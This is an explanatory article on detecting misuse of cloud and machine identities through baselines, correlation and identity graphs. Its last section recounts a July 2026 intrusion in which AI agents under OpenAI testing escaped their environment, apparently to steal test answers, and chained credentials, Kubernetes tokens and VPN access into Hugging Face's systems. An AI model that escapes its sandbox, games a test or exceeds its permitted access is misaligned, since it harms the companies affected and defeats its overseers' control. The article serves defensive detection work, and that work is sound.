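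The same threshold doesn't suit every role. If a role has made only 100 calls, an event it has never produced has a probability of 1/300 and scores 8.2 bits. With a threshold of 12 bits, the detector can't raise an alert for that role until it has made almost 3,900 calls. The document-search program reaches that number in two days, but a role that somebody uses once a week might take years.

A rarity score for actions also misses a thief who only sends questions to the program's usual model, because each of the thief's calls scores 0.3 bits, the same as the program's own calls. To catch that thief, the detector has to score other fields, such as the network, or count the calls.

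Elastic's *Unusual City For a GCP Event* (2025) describes a rule that uses a machine-learning job to find Google Cloud actions coming from a city unusual for that action. The job compares the city with the action's history, not the identity's, so it would miss a thief in a city where the company's own staff often perform the same action. Elastic gives the alert low severity. Elastic's *Unusual Country For a GCP Event* lists harmless causes, including changed automation scripts, expansion into new regions and employee travel.

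Nandan and colleagues at CrowdStrike built a simpler score, based on counts, to compare with their own model. An event gains points for each attribute that falls in the lowest quarter of the account's counts for that attribute. Their example weights are 0.2 for a rare service, 0.15 for a rare resource, 0.1 for a rare type of event and 0.05 for rare client software. Errors and bursts of more than 50 events in five minutes add more points, and the detector reports any event that scores at least 0.5. With these weights, an event that is rare in all four respects scores exactly 0.5, and one that is rare in only three is reported only if there is also an error or a burst. The score leaves out the network address, so using stolen credentials from a new network would not add points by itself.

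### Peer groups

A first-seen rule would flag a new data scientist the first time she opens the training data store, but the alert is probably false if all her colleagues read that store every day. In *Who Do I Belong To?*, an article for the security company Exabeam, Lin (2016) suggests lowering the risk score when a user's peers do the same thing and raising it when they don't.

The detector first has to identify a user's peers. According to Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*, Sentinel ranks a user's 20 closest peers by the groups they share, giving small groups more weight. It uses TF-IDF, a text-search formula that gives rare words more weight than common ones. In the usual form of the calculation, a mailing list that includes everyone in a 1,000-person company has a weight of log₂(1,000/1,000), or zero, while a ten-person machine-learning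 team there has a weight of log₂(1,000/10), or about 6.6. Lin proposes calculating peers from what users access, which helps when the official groups are out of date.

Neither approach is easy to apply to machine identities. Programs don't belong to mailing lists. Splunk, which sells log analysis software, limits user peer groups to accounts with activity in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of company accounts, so an AWS role without such activity would have no peer group there. Copies of the same program in other regions would make better peers, since they run the same code.

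Comparing an identity with its peers can also hide an attack. If an attacker takes over a data scientist's account and reads data that her colleagues read every day, the comparison lowers the anomaly score, even if she had never opened that data herself.

### Isolation forests

Sometimes each measurement is normal and only the combination is odd. The document-search program may often make 300 calls an hour in the afternoon and a handful at 3 a.m., but never 300 at 3 a.m. An *isolation forest*, a method that Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, can find such combinations:

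1. Describe each past hour by several numbers, such as the time of day, the number of calls, the share of errors and the average tokens per call.
2. Draw a random sample of hours, typically 256.
3. Choose one of the measurements at random and split the sample at a random point between its lowest and highest values.
4. Split each part again in the same way until the hours are separate or a depth limit stops the process. The result is one tree.
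5. Build many trees, typically 100, and find the average number of splits it takes to separate the hour under examination from the rest.

An unusual hour has few others near it, so it takes fewer splits to separate from the rest. Its score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of splits it needs and c is the average expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 hours. An hour that needs an average of four splits scores 0.76, and one that needs 10.2 scores 0.5.

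An analyst can't tell from the score which measurement caused it. The method also works better with numbers than with names, such as actions and countries, which have no natural order to split on. The trees go out of date unless the company rebuilds them from recent data. Nandan and colleagues avoided frequent retraining by using a graph neural network, a more complex model that updates its record of each account and resource as new events arrive.

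### Programs are more regular than people

A program runs the same code every time, usually from the same few networks and through the same software library. Its baseline can therefore be narrower than that of an employee, who may travel or switch to a new laptop.

Microsoft Entra has a detector for application sign-ins. According to Microsoft, it learns an application's usual sign-in pattern over 2 to 60 days, then raises an alert if a later sign-in has an unfamiliar IP address or network, country, target resource, client program or credential type. It also checks whether the IP address has changed between a hosting company's and another kind. A program that has always signed in from a data centre would not normally switch to a home broadband connection. The detector doesn't cover Azure's managed identities, but Microsoft Sentinel can now build baselines from their sign-ins.

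An experiment by Entro, which sells protection for machine identities, gives some idea of how the use of a key changes when it is stolen. Entro's researchers published working AWS keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit and recorded every attempt to use them, according to Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild*. The first attempt came after 17 minutes on average, and after nine in the fastest case. Most requests came from scripts, and many identified their client as Amazon's Python library. Some identified it as a Mozilla browser, although keys of this kind are meant for programs.

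One visitor with a browser made nine consecutive `GetFoundationModelAvailability` calls to find out which models the account could use. Another checked the account's spending with `GetCostAndUsage`. Intruders then tried hundreds of times to run models, but every attempt failed because Entro had restricted the keys' permissions.

Cabra recommends watching for a machine identity that suddenly uses a browser. The rule is sensible because the document-search program's key should never produce a browser entry, but it would have missed most of the requests in this experiment. A script that uses Amazon's Python library looks much like the legitimate program unless the detector also compares version numbers, operating systems or networks. A script can also send any client description, so the browser's name doesn't prove Cabra's inference that a person was at the keyboard. Entro's keys had no legitimate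 users, so the experiment doesn't show how many false alarms the rule would cause in a working account.

### What Amazon, Microsoft and Google disclose

GuardDuty has modelled the requests in each customer's account since at least March 2021. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty introduces new machine learning capability* (2021) announced a version that month that used "probabilistic predictions" to separate malicious activity from unusual but harmless activity. Each anomaly alert shows which factors were unusual for the identity, the account or the storage location. GuardDuty also labels past behaviour by how often it occurs: "rare" for less than monthly, "infrequent" for several times a month, and "frequent" for at least once a week. AWS doesn't give the formula or the threshold for deciding that an event is anomalous.

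In July 2026 AWS added AI Protection, an optional part of GuardDuty, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS Security Hub expands coverage to Microsoft Azure* (2026). AI Protection builds a baseline for each identity and account that calls models through Bedrock or SageMaker. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* lists the inputs as the operation, the model, the source address and the organisation that runs its network, and the client software. A separate alert covers average input and output tokens, but GuardDuty raises it only if an unusual number of tokens coincides with other unusual signs. Both this alert and the one based on the other inputs have low severity by default.

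AI Protection can also analyse model calls that are missing from a customer's own logs. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection* explains that the service collects data events through its own channel, so customers don't have to turn on data-event logging. The model operations it lists include the one at Bedrock's newer endpoint, where CloudTrail doesn't record calls by default. Customers pay for the volume of data that GuardDuty analyses. The events go to GuardDuty, so an analyst who wants to search the full record afterwards still needs a CloudTrail trail.

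Microsoft publishes more detail about time. The table gives the number of days of history that Sentinel uses for each comparison, according to Microsoft.

| What Sentinel compares | First time for this user | Uncommon for this user | Uncommon among peers or in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 180 | 10 | 180 |
| Resource | 180 | 10 | 180 |
| Country | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Internet provider | 30 | 10 | 30 |
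| Browser | 30 | 10 | 30 |

When a user performs a task on the first of each month, the previous occurrence always falls outside the ten-day history, so the task may count as uncommon for that user but not as the user's first time doing it. Each comparison produces only a true or false flag. Microsoft advises customers to write rules that require several of these flags together, because the activity behind a single flag may be harmless.

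Sentinel also has six ready-made anomaly models for AWS logs, which produce scores from 0 to 1 with reasons for each. Some of its other anomaly models train on 7 to 21 days of data, according to Microsoft. Sentinel doesn't analyse every AWS operation, and Microsoft's examples concern sign-ins, permission changes, secrets and file reads. A company that wants to protect Bedrock should check whether the operations it cares about are on the published list. Sentinel keeps a separate baseline for each cloud, so it doesn't use an employee's Azure history to judge her activity on AWS.

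Google's detectors for AI services are narrower. Google Cloud lists alerts for activity from a new geography, for a service account that becomes active after a dormant period, and for unusual cases of one identity acting through another. The dormancy alert is well suited to catching an attacker who uses a forgotten service account, because any activity on that account is abnormal. The geography alert would miss an attacker who rents a server in the country where the victim already works.

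### When the history misleads

A new project has no history to learn from. Microsoft says Sentinel typically needs 7 to 14 days of steady logs to learn what is normal, and until then the project's owner has to rely on fixed rules. New resources cause false alerts even for old accounts. Nandan and colleagues found that companies routinely create resources in ways that set off bursts of these alerts, so they added another model that ignores the resource and estimates only how likely the account was to produce that kind of event.

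Software releases change many things at once. The next version of the document-search program might list the available models when it starts, which would score 15.9 bits. An updated library would change the client description on every call. An analyst can compare the time of the alert with the release record. Microsoft recommends filters that last only as long as the planned change and warns against excluding an automated account from all checks.

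Training runs look like mass data theft because they read so much data at once. A company that trains a model once a month may read its entire dataset in two days and hardly touch it for the next four weeks. A seven-day baseline never contains the previous run, so every run looks new. A longer baseline contains earlier runs but averages them with weeks of little activity. Comparing the reads with the training system's list of jobs works better, since reads on this scale with no job running need an explanation whenever they occur.

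Shared accounts make the baseline too broad. If an administrator in Dublin and another in Singapore use the same login, the detector learns to treat both locations and both sets of habits as normal, and a thief can imitate either. The same happens when programs share a role. If the document-search program shared its role with a nightly job that lists models, listing models would no longer be rare for that role. Giving each program its own role narrows the baselines and limits what a thief can do with any one role.

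If an intruder is already active while a detector is learning, the intruder's activity becomes part of the baseline. In Permiso's decoy account, intruders tested the leaked key for almost six weeks before the heavy use began. A detector that started a two-week learning period in the second week would have included those tests in its baseline. Nandan and colleagues describe the same problem with a burst of "Access Denied" errors in the training data, which a model would learn to treat as routine. They changed the training so that the model rates events with severe errors as unusual however often they occur. This in effect adds a fixed rule to the baseline, and it helps only with signs of attack that somebody has anticipated. An intruder who made only successful, ordinary-looking requests during the learning period would still pass as normal, as would one who later deliberately imitated the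 identity's usual activity.

AI agents weaken the assumption that programs behave regularly. An agent chooses its next action from the task and from what it has just read, so the same code can produce different requests every day. If an agent makes 2,000 calls a day and one in 500 is of a type new to it, a first-seen rule raises four false alarms a day. Rarity scores don't help much either. If the agent spread 60,000 calls evenly over 200 types of event, each type would score 7.6 bits, and none would stand out.

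Some of an agent's behaviour is still stable. It usually runs on the same machines, uses the same software and calls the same few models, so a baseline of those features can reveal a thief who uses its credentials elsewhere. That baseline won't detect an injected instruction that makes the agent itself misbehave. For example, an agent that follows instructions in a malicious email and reads a stored password would still call its usual model from its usual address. AWS collects events from Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents, but the baseline it describes for AI Protection covers model calls. GuardDuty's general anomaly model might flag the password read, but only if the agent rarely reads passwords.

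A company can make an agent's behaviour easier to describe by giving each kind of task a separate role with few permissions. An agent that summarises invoices would then have a short list of permitted actions, and attempting any other action would leave a refusal in the log.

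## How separate events are joined into one case

A denied request in the log may come from an intruder or from a programmer who forgot to ask for a permission. Most other anomalies are just as ambiguous, so detection systems group alerts that share an identity, a credential, a resource or a time into one case. Security staff call this *correlation*.

### Why one anomaly is weak evidence

Suppose a company's identities start 100,000 sessions a day, and one of them is hostile. A detector catches 90 percent of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. *Bayes' rule* gives the chance that a flagged session is hostile. In its odds form, the rule is:

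odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

Before the alarm, the odds that a session is hostile are 1 to 99,999. The detector flags 90 percent of hostile sessions and 1 percent of harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio, the first rate divided by the second, is 90. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 90 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.09 percent. This is the detector's *precision*, the share of its alarms that are real attacks.

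If a second, independent signal of the same strength also flags the session, the odds increase by another factor of 90 and become 8,100 to 99,999. A third such signal makes them 729,000 to 99,999. The table shows the daily result if the company opens a case only when every signal is present.

| Signals required | Hostile sessions caught, on average | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
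|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| Two | 0.81 | 10 | 7.5% |
| Three | 0.73 | 0.1 | 88% |
| Three, on the day of a software release | 0.73 | 100 | 0.7% |

Requiring all three signals raises the share of hostile sessions missed from 10 to 27 percent, but it cuts false alarms from 1,000 a day to one every ten days.

The multiplication works only if the signals are independent, meaning that within the harmless sessions, and within the hostile ones, one alarm doesn't make the others more likely. A new release of the document-search program could set off three signals at once. Its updated library would register as unfamiliar client software, its new machines would have unfamiliar addresses, and it would list the available models when it starts, an action the role has never performed. The last row of the table assumes that the release affects 100 sessions, but even one such session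 a day would reduce the chance that an alarm is right from 88 to 40 percent.

Microsoft Sentinel's flags can also share a cause. A business trip can produce a new country and a new internet provider at once, so requiring both flags is hardly stricter than requiring one.

People who judge an alarm without considering how rare attacks are commit the *base-rate fallacy*. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated its effect on a small network with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. If a detector caught both intrusions and wrongly flagged 1 event in 100,000, 66 percent of its alarms would be right. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be. At the lower false-alarm rate, a detector that caught only 70 percent of intrusions would still be right in 58 percent of its alarms. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness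 depends mainly on how well it suppresses false alarms.

Drawing on research on operators in power stations and factories, Axelsson suggested that most people would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. By that standard, two independent signals in the example above are still far from enough. Madireddy (2025), in *Graph Neural Network–Based Adaptive Threat Detection for Cloud Identity and Access Management*, reports a false positive rate of 4 percent for a learned model on synthetic logs. At that rate, 100,000 sessions would produce about 4,000 false alarms.

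For the calculation, Axelsson assumes that each intrusion affects a single event, but acknowledges that someone using a stolen identity might affect many more. Correlation uses those extra events, but the system has to wait for them. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* says that acting on every signal is costly and that ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. The intruder carries on while the defender waits. In July 2026, Hugging Face failed to join its alerts in time.

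### Following a credential from one system to the next

Before a system can combine alerts, it has to establish that they concern the same intruder, whose credential may change several times during an attack. Suppose someone steals a developer's long-term key from the company that runs the document-search program. The intruder then:

1. uses the key to assume a deployment role, and receives a temporary credential;
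2. uses the temporary credential to enter the Kubernetes cluster;
3. creates a token for the document-search program's service account;
4. exchanges the token for the program's AWS role and starts calling models.

The intruder now appears in the logs under five identities: the developer's user account, the deployment role, a Kubernetes user, the service account and the program's role. The table shows what an investigator can use to connect them.

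| Step | What connects the records | Where the thread can break |
|---|---|---|
| The key assumes a role | The temporary key's identifier | The role belongs to another AWS account |
| The role enters the cluster | The same identifier, in the cluster's audit log | The audit log is off, as it is by default on EKS |
| The cluster issues a token | The token's identifier | The cluster runs an old version of Kubernetes |
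| The token obtains an AWS role | The service account's name | Several pods use the same service account |

CloudTrail records of actions taken under an assumed role show the role but not the user. To trace a suspicious action, an investigator takes the temporary key's identifier from its record and searches for the `AssumeRole` request that issued the key. CloudTrail usually removes the response from its records of read-only requests, but for `AssumeRole` it keeps everything except the secret, so the record contains both the caller's key identifier and the new temporary one. If the caller was also using a temporary key, the investigator repeats the search with that key's identifier.

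When a caller assumes a role in another account, AWS logs the request in both accounts and gives the two records a shared identifier. In AWS's example, the caller identity section of the role owner's record contains an account number and an internal ID, but not the user's name or key. The name appears elsewhere in that record only because the user included it in the session name and source identity. If those fields don't identify the user, the role owner needs help from the other account to identify the caller. If AWS denies the request, the role owner's log has no record of it.

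If administrators require a source identity, most of these searches are unnecessary. Nobody can change this label during the session, but AWS doesn't control its value, according to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*. Unless a policy ties the label to the user's real name, an intruder can enter a colleague's name. CloudTrail also omits the label when an AWS service acts on an employee's behalf. Red Canary found that the first `AssumeRole` record includes the label in the request and the response but not in the section that identifies the caller. A search limited to that section would miss the start of the chain.

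GitHub's *AWS IAM Authenticator for Kubernetes* explains how a client can use an AWS credential to get a Kubernetes identity. The client signs a request for AWS to identify the credential's owner, but sends it to the cluster. The cluster forwards it to AWS, which checks the signature and returns the AWS identity. The cluster then uses a fixed list to assign a Kubernetes user and groups to that identity. The client can reuse the signed request as a token for 15 minutes.

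Several AWS identities can map to the same Kubernetes user, so the username alone may not show who made a request. The cluster's audit log also records the access key ID, which investigators can look up in CloudTrail. Developers added the role and session name to the log in May 2021, according to GitHub's *Enrich Audit Logs with additional AWS Identity details* (2021). The session name is weaker evidence than the key ID, because a user who assumes a role directly can choose almost any name.

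Inside the cluster, each service account token has its own identifier, which Kubernetes records when it issues the token and whenever someone uses it. This feature became generally available in version 1.32. In an example from the Kubernetes design document *KEP-4193*, an administrator notices strange requests from a service account, finds the token's identifier in the log, and then searches for the entry that recorded the token's creation, which shows who requested the token. Google Cloud's *Verify identity issuance and usage* shows that Google's Kubernetes logs also include the identifier.

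detection.fyi's *Kubernetes Service Account Token Created via TokenRequest API* covers the intruder's next step. It warns that an attacker may create tokens for more privileged service accounts, including ones tied to AWS roles, and use them to get from the cluster into the cloud.

How much CloudTrail records about this step depends on how the company gives AWS roles to its pods. *EKS Role Unchaining* (2024), by the cloud security company Mitiga, compares the two methods. If the pod's token goes straight to Amazon's token service, the record shows the service account and its namespace (a named section of the cluster), but not the pod. If an agent on the node obtains the credentials, the record also names the pod and the cluster. Mitiga doesn't list the token's identifier among the fields for either method. If the document-search program's own pods are obtaining credentials at the same time,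 the investigator may have to identify the intruder's exchange by its address and time.

The link between events can also be lost before the first AWS request. Many employees sign in through IAM Identity Center, Amazon's sign-in service for company staff. AWS's *CloudTrail use cases for IAM Identity Center* describes one identifier for the sign-in sequence and another for the user's later actions in the web portal. The second identifier can't connect those actions to the sign-in, so an analyst has to rely on other details, such as the user and the time.

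Microsoft has made it easier to link events across its own services. Investigators previously relied on complicated searches "often with limited accuracy", according to Microsoft's *Strengthen identity threat detection and response with linkable token identifiers* (2025). Now all the tokens from one interactive sign-in share a session identifier, and each token also has a unique one. Microsoft lists five sources that record these identifiers: Entra's sign-in logs, Microsoft Graph's activity logs, and the audit logs of Exchange, SharePoint and Teams. Some Exchange entries still lack them, including entries from background processes. The list omits the Azure resource logs that record calls to hosted models, so an analyst could follow a stolen session through a victim's email and files but might lose track of it when the intruder called a model.

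### Sequence rules

A sequence rule raises an alert when certain events occur in a set order within a set time. For example, Elastic's rule for Bedrock matches a model listing followed by a call with the same key. Sequence rules can detect attacks whose individual steps are too common to alert on. For the intruder above, a rule might require a role assumption, an entry to the cluster and a new service account token within an hour.

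The typical error is missing an attack because the intruder changes credentials or waits too long between steps. Manivannan and Alharthi built a prototype that investigates access to decoy files in Amazon's storage service. It groups events together until 15 minutes pass without activity. It fully reconstructed nine of ten test attacks. In the tenth, 20 minutes passed between listing the files and reading them, so the prototype reported separate incidents. The test shows that a short pause can easily defeat the method, but not how often real intruders pause, because the researchers wrote the attacks themselves.

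A longer window catches intruders who wait longer between steps, but it also joins more unrelated events. Suppose harmless users assume a certain role 50 times a day, and each of them creates a token about once every six hours, at random. With a 15-minute window, a rule that flags a role assumption followed by a token creation raises about two false alarms a day. With a 24-hour window, it raises about 49, because nearly everyone who assumes the role creates a token within a day.

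Log entries that arrive late or out of order also cause errors, because a rule that checks entries on arrival may process a model call before the listing that preceded it. The rule has to compare when the events occurred and search far enough back to include late entries.

### Risk points

Some systems assign points to each alert and open a case when an identity's total passes a threshold. The order of events doesn't matter, so nobody has to predict how an attack will proceed.

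If the points are logarithms of likelihood ratios, adding points is the same as multiplying ratios in Bayes' rule. On a base-2 scale, each signal in the earlier example is worth 6.5 points. The odds of an attack start at 1 to 99,999, so the company needs 16.6 points to reach an even chance. Two signals provide 13 points and three provide 19.5. If someone assigns points by judgement instead, a total of 80 doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

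Point systems tend to flag harmless identities that are busy. A role with 1,000 harmless sessions a day would set off about ten false alarms, worth 65 points. If points expire after 24 hours, this role still crosses the threshold every day, while an intruder who sets off one alert a day never does. Scoring each session separately keeps false alarms from adding up across sessions, but makes it harder to detect an intruder who spreads the work over many sessions. Another option is to compare an identity's total with its usual total, provided the intruder wasn't already active when the system calculated the usual total.

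A system that only adds points also leaves out evidence that a session is harmless. In the example, a detector that raises no alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.99, or about −3.3 points. If two detectors flag a session and a third examines it without raising an alarm, the third result lowers the chance of an attack from 7.5 percent to 0.8 percent.

Alerts with a common cause also inflate the total. To limit this, the system can group alerts that one event, such as a release or a trip, could explain, and count only the highest-scoring alert in each group. Someone still has to decide which alerts belong together.

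Vectra joins records from networks, identity services and clouds, and scores activity by how far an attack seems to have progressed. Gupta (2026), in *How Vectra AI Secures the AI Enterprise*, reports that customers with more than 1,000 identities found that fewer than ten needed investigation. Gupta, a product manager at the company, doesn't give the period or say how many attacks the product missed, so the small number of identities to investigate isn't evidence that it detects attacks reliably.

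### Identity graphs

An identity graph can connect an intruder's actions even when the intruder switches identities. In Madireddy's version, users, roles and resources are points, and each access is a line between two of them, labelled with the action and the time. Manivannan and Alharthi also include credentials and network addresses. They draw a line for a role assumption only if the identity lookup returned an explicit chain of roles, not because two names look alike. In the example, lines would run from the developer's account to the document-search program's role, so alerts about any of the five identities could go into one case. An analyst, a learned model or a language model can then examine the whole case.

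Graphs often join unrelated events. If 500 sessions a day come through one office's network address, a false positive rate of 1 percent produces about five false alerts a day. A graph that joins sessions by address puts those alerts into a single case, which has three or more alerts on about seven days in eight. An analyst who treats three alerts as strong evidence would investigate the office almost every day.

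Manivannan and Alharthi warn about this error and its opposite, splitting one attack into many groups because the intruder keeps getting new credentials. Their prototype doesn't fully avoid the second error because it groups events that have the same address, key, recorded identity and storage location, and looks for the original account only afterwards. An intruder who renews a credential therefore starts a new group.

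The rules for joining events exclude fields that an intruder can choose, such as file names and the description of the client software, because the intruder could otherwise decide how the system groups the evidence. Some source addresses are unreliable for the same reason. A Kubernetes audit entry can list several, and the client can set all but the last, according to Google Cloud's *Kubernetes audit logs*.

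A cautious design joins alerts automatically only when the logs show that one credential produced another. It treats a shared address or file store as a possible link for the analyst to check. This prevents the office case above, but it will leave some attacks split across several cases. For example, if an intruder reads a database password from the company's secret store and signs in to the database from another address, CloudTrail records the read and the database may record the sign-in, but the two records may not share an identifier. The system can connect them only if somebody has recorded which database account the password belongs to.

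## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking ability. They broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Both companies have published long accounts, so readers can compare what the agents did with how the defenders' tools responded.

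### From a data-processing worker to the source code

The main account from the victim's side is Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a timeline published on 27 July. It covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the extract in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face recovered these actions from the agents' own logs, found on an outside machine the agents had used as a base, and matched them with its own platform records. Most victims never get an intruder's logs. The total measures how active the agents were. It doesn't show how many of their actions Hugging Face's monitoring could have seen at the time.

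The agents spent the first two days mostly outside Hugging Face. Hatagale estimates in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, an article for the penetration-testing company SecureLayer7, that they spent about two and a half days inside. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Most actions achieved nothing, and Hatagale counts only 56, or 0.3 percent, that moved data out.

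OpenAI's technical report and Hatagale's article describe the main stages:

1. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. The credentials still worked and allowed uploads.
2. On 11 July, agents uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing software. A worker, one of the containers that process datasets, first returned some of its own files, including credentials. Later, workers ran the agents' commands. The agents eventually ran commands on 41 workers.
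3. From a worker, the agents obtained temporary AWS credentials belonging to the node underneath it.
4. They used these credentials to act in the Kubernetes cluster as the node itself, requested tokens for other service accounts, and took full control of a node.
5. They read a stored secret that held a VPN key and the credential of a tool for managing access to clusters. Hugging Face had mistakenly given this one credential administrator rights on several clusters.
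6. They enrolled machines in Hugging Face's VPN, which got them past the network limits around its source code.
7. They downloaded four private code repositories and opened a pull request, a proposal to change the code, in a private repository.

The agents went from running commands on one worker to having administrator access across clusters in under 13 hours. The accounts differ on the extent of that access. Hatagale says the agents became administrators of two clusters within one second. OpenAI reports that the agents listed about 54 clusters they might reach, then gained administrator-level access to one connected cluster and created a powerful pod in another.

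The second stage exploited software flaws, but the later stages relied mainly on credentials that Hugging Face's systems accepted. This is consistent with the argument for monitoring identities, although the audit log might have contained no sign of the attack until the agents were already inside.

### What each stage could have left in the logs

Elastic, which sells detection software, has published a list of that software's rules that match behaviour in this intrusion. It worked from public accounts of the intrusion, did not replay Hugging Face's logs, and doesn't claim complete coverage. The table pairs each stage of the intrusion inside Hugging Face with a record that could show it and one of the listed rules.

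| Stage | Possible record | Elastic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Commands run on a worker | Records of programs started on the worker | Suspicious Child Execution via Web Server |
| Use of the node's AWS credentials | CloudTrail | AWS EC2 Role GetCallerIdentity from New Source AS Organization |
| Requests for Kubernetes tokens | Cluster audit log | Kubernetes Service Account Token Created via TokenRequest API |
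| Control of a node | Cluster audit log | Kubernetes Privileged Pod Created |
| Reading the shared credential | Cluster audit log | Kubernetes Secret get or list from Node or Pod Service Account |
| Enrolment in the VPN | The VPN service's log; records of programs started on the enrolled machine | Potential Tunneling via Tailscaled |
| Access to source code | The code host's audit log | None listed |

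The worker rule flags a service that starts an unexpected program, such as a command shell. It could have caught the agents running commands, but not the earlier file theft, because the worker returned the files without starting a new program.

The AWS rule raises an alert when a request for AWS to confirm the identity of a server's role comes from a network the role hasn't used before. It would catch an agent that tried the stolen credentials from an outside machine. It could miss the step into Kubernetes, because the cluster forwards the signed identity request to AWS, so CloudTrail may record the cluster's address.

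Token requests are also weak evidence, because nodes routinely request tokens for their own pods and the agents were posing as a node. Unfamiliar client software would be a better sign, and several of Elastic's other Kubernetes rules check for it.

The rule for privileged pods is more promising. Such a pod can have almost complete control over its node, which ordinary applications don't need. Hatagale reports that the agents created theirs using a storage driver's permissions, which Hugging Face had set so broadly that the driver could create pods anywhere in the cluster. A first-seen rule might also have caught this, if the driver had never created a pod before. According to noze, the agents created a privileged pod at 19:53 UTC on Saturday and used the shared administrator credential at 22:43. An alert about the pod would have given an analyst almost three hours to stop them before they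 used the credential.

Misuse of the shared credential would have been harder to detect because the access tool normally used it on several clusters, so its baseline would already have included activity on all of them. Hugging Face's mistake also made the credential more useful to a thief.

Elastic's VPN rule covers machines that run Elastic's software. OpenAI says the agents enrolled an outside machine, where Hugging Face had no monitoring, so the VPN service's own log would have been a better place to look. Sources disagree about how many enrolments the agents made. Hatagale reports 181 over the campaign, in which case counting new enrolments might have exposed them. However, noze says the agents reached 181 devices that were already enrolled, so there may have been only a few new enrolments.

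The agents also stole a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, so they could make valid tokens themselves. Hugging Face would have no record of issuing a forged token, so investigators can't trace it back to the request that created it. A company could detect a forged token by its missing record, but only if it logs every token it issues and checks each one against that log when somebody uses it.

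Elastic also lists signs that an AI agent is behind an attack, such as repeating commands that have already succeeded or following a skilled step with a pointless one. It recommends using these signs only as context for other alerts. Ordinary faulty scripts also repeat commands.

### Why nobody was paged

The first disclosure and the later timeline seem to differ on how well detection worked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) says the company uses a language model to triage its security telemetry and flagged the compromise by correlating the resulting signals. Vectra AI concluded from this that correlation had caught the intrusion, since the individual anomalies were only noise.

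According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), several security tools produced signals, and an AI agent combined them and recognised an attack. But the system underestimated the attack's severity and did not page the on-call staff. Hatagale gives the same account and calls the failure "an escalation bug, not a blind spot". Miggo, another security company, also says the system correlated the signals correctly but gave them the wrong priority.

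noze reads the timeline differently. It says correlation was missing, because nobody raised the severity of the alerts and the pieces never came together during the attack.

The two Hugging Face documents are compatible if the software combined the alerts but gave the result too low a severity to page anyone. The first disclosure supports this reading, because its fixes include a change to alerting so that a high-severity signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The company would have had little reason to do this if the original alert had reached someone promptly. noze also mentions the low severity, so noze may mean only that no person had the full picture in time.

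None of these accounts gives the time when the software linked the alerts or when it first alerted a person, so the length of the delay is unknown. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". According to noze, the last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut network access. A page sent when the agents first used the shared credential would have come more than 39 hours before that last action.

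It is also unclear whether the low rating was a mistake or reflected how weak the evidence looked. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the timeline as saying that the defenders had to correlate "thousands of low-signal events across several systems" while the agents kept trying new routes. Rob Lee similarly says on SANS, a security training site, that the agents' early probes individually fell below the thresholds for escalation. Lee helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem of the incident, which Hugging Face's responders reviewed.

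If the problem was a wrong setting, correcting it may be enough. But if the joined alerts looked much like harmless cases, rating them all higher would send more false alarms to the on-call staff. Paging someone for every joined case is reasonable at two cases a weekend, but not at two hundred. Outsiders can't judge the software's precision without knowing how many other cases it had joined.

Patel suggests automating part of the response, such as locking an identity once the evidence is strong enough. This could have saved hours at Hugging Face, but only if the system had rated the evidence correctly. An automated response that depended on the same severity rating as the on-call page would not have started either.

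OpenAI had also misjudged an early warning. Its report says that on 27 June a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a search for open services on a network, inside its research environment. Responders traced the activity to an earlier run of the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. On 19 July, unusual identity-related requests by internal research roles triggered another alert. OpenAI then stopped the active tests, and the next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials.

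The July alert shows that monitoring identities can expose this kind of intruder. But later activity on OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended.

### Reconstructing the attack

Hugging Face used language models to rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from false leads, because reading more than 17,000 recorded events by hand would have taken too long. Hosted commercial models, which ZenML identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, blocked much of this work because it involved real attack commands. Their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

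Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Because anyone can download the model, Hugging Face could run it on its own machines, which kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, but nobody repeated the work by hand to compare.

A plain search of the logs found only about a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually recovered, because the agents had disguised the rest. A company that replaced only the credentials found by that search could have left most of the stolen ones working. Hugging Face also replaced credentials for clusters the agents had not directly accessed, so it did not depend on having a complete list of what was stolen.

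The agents' logs did not reliably show what had happened. Lee says responders had to work through the agents' monologues and code from the test that looked like *rootkits*, software that hides an intruder on a machine. Because they could not tell the test code from real rootkits, they rebuilt about a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure from clean copies.

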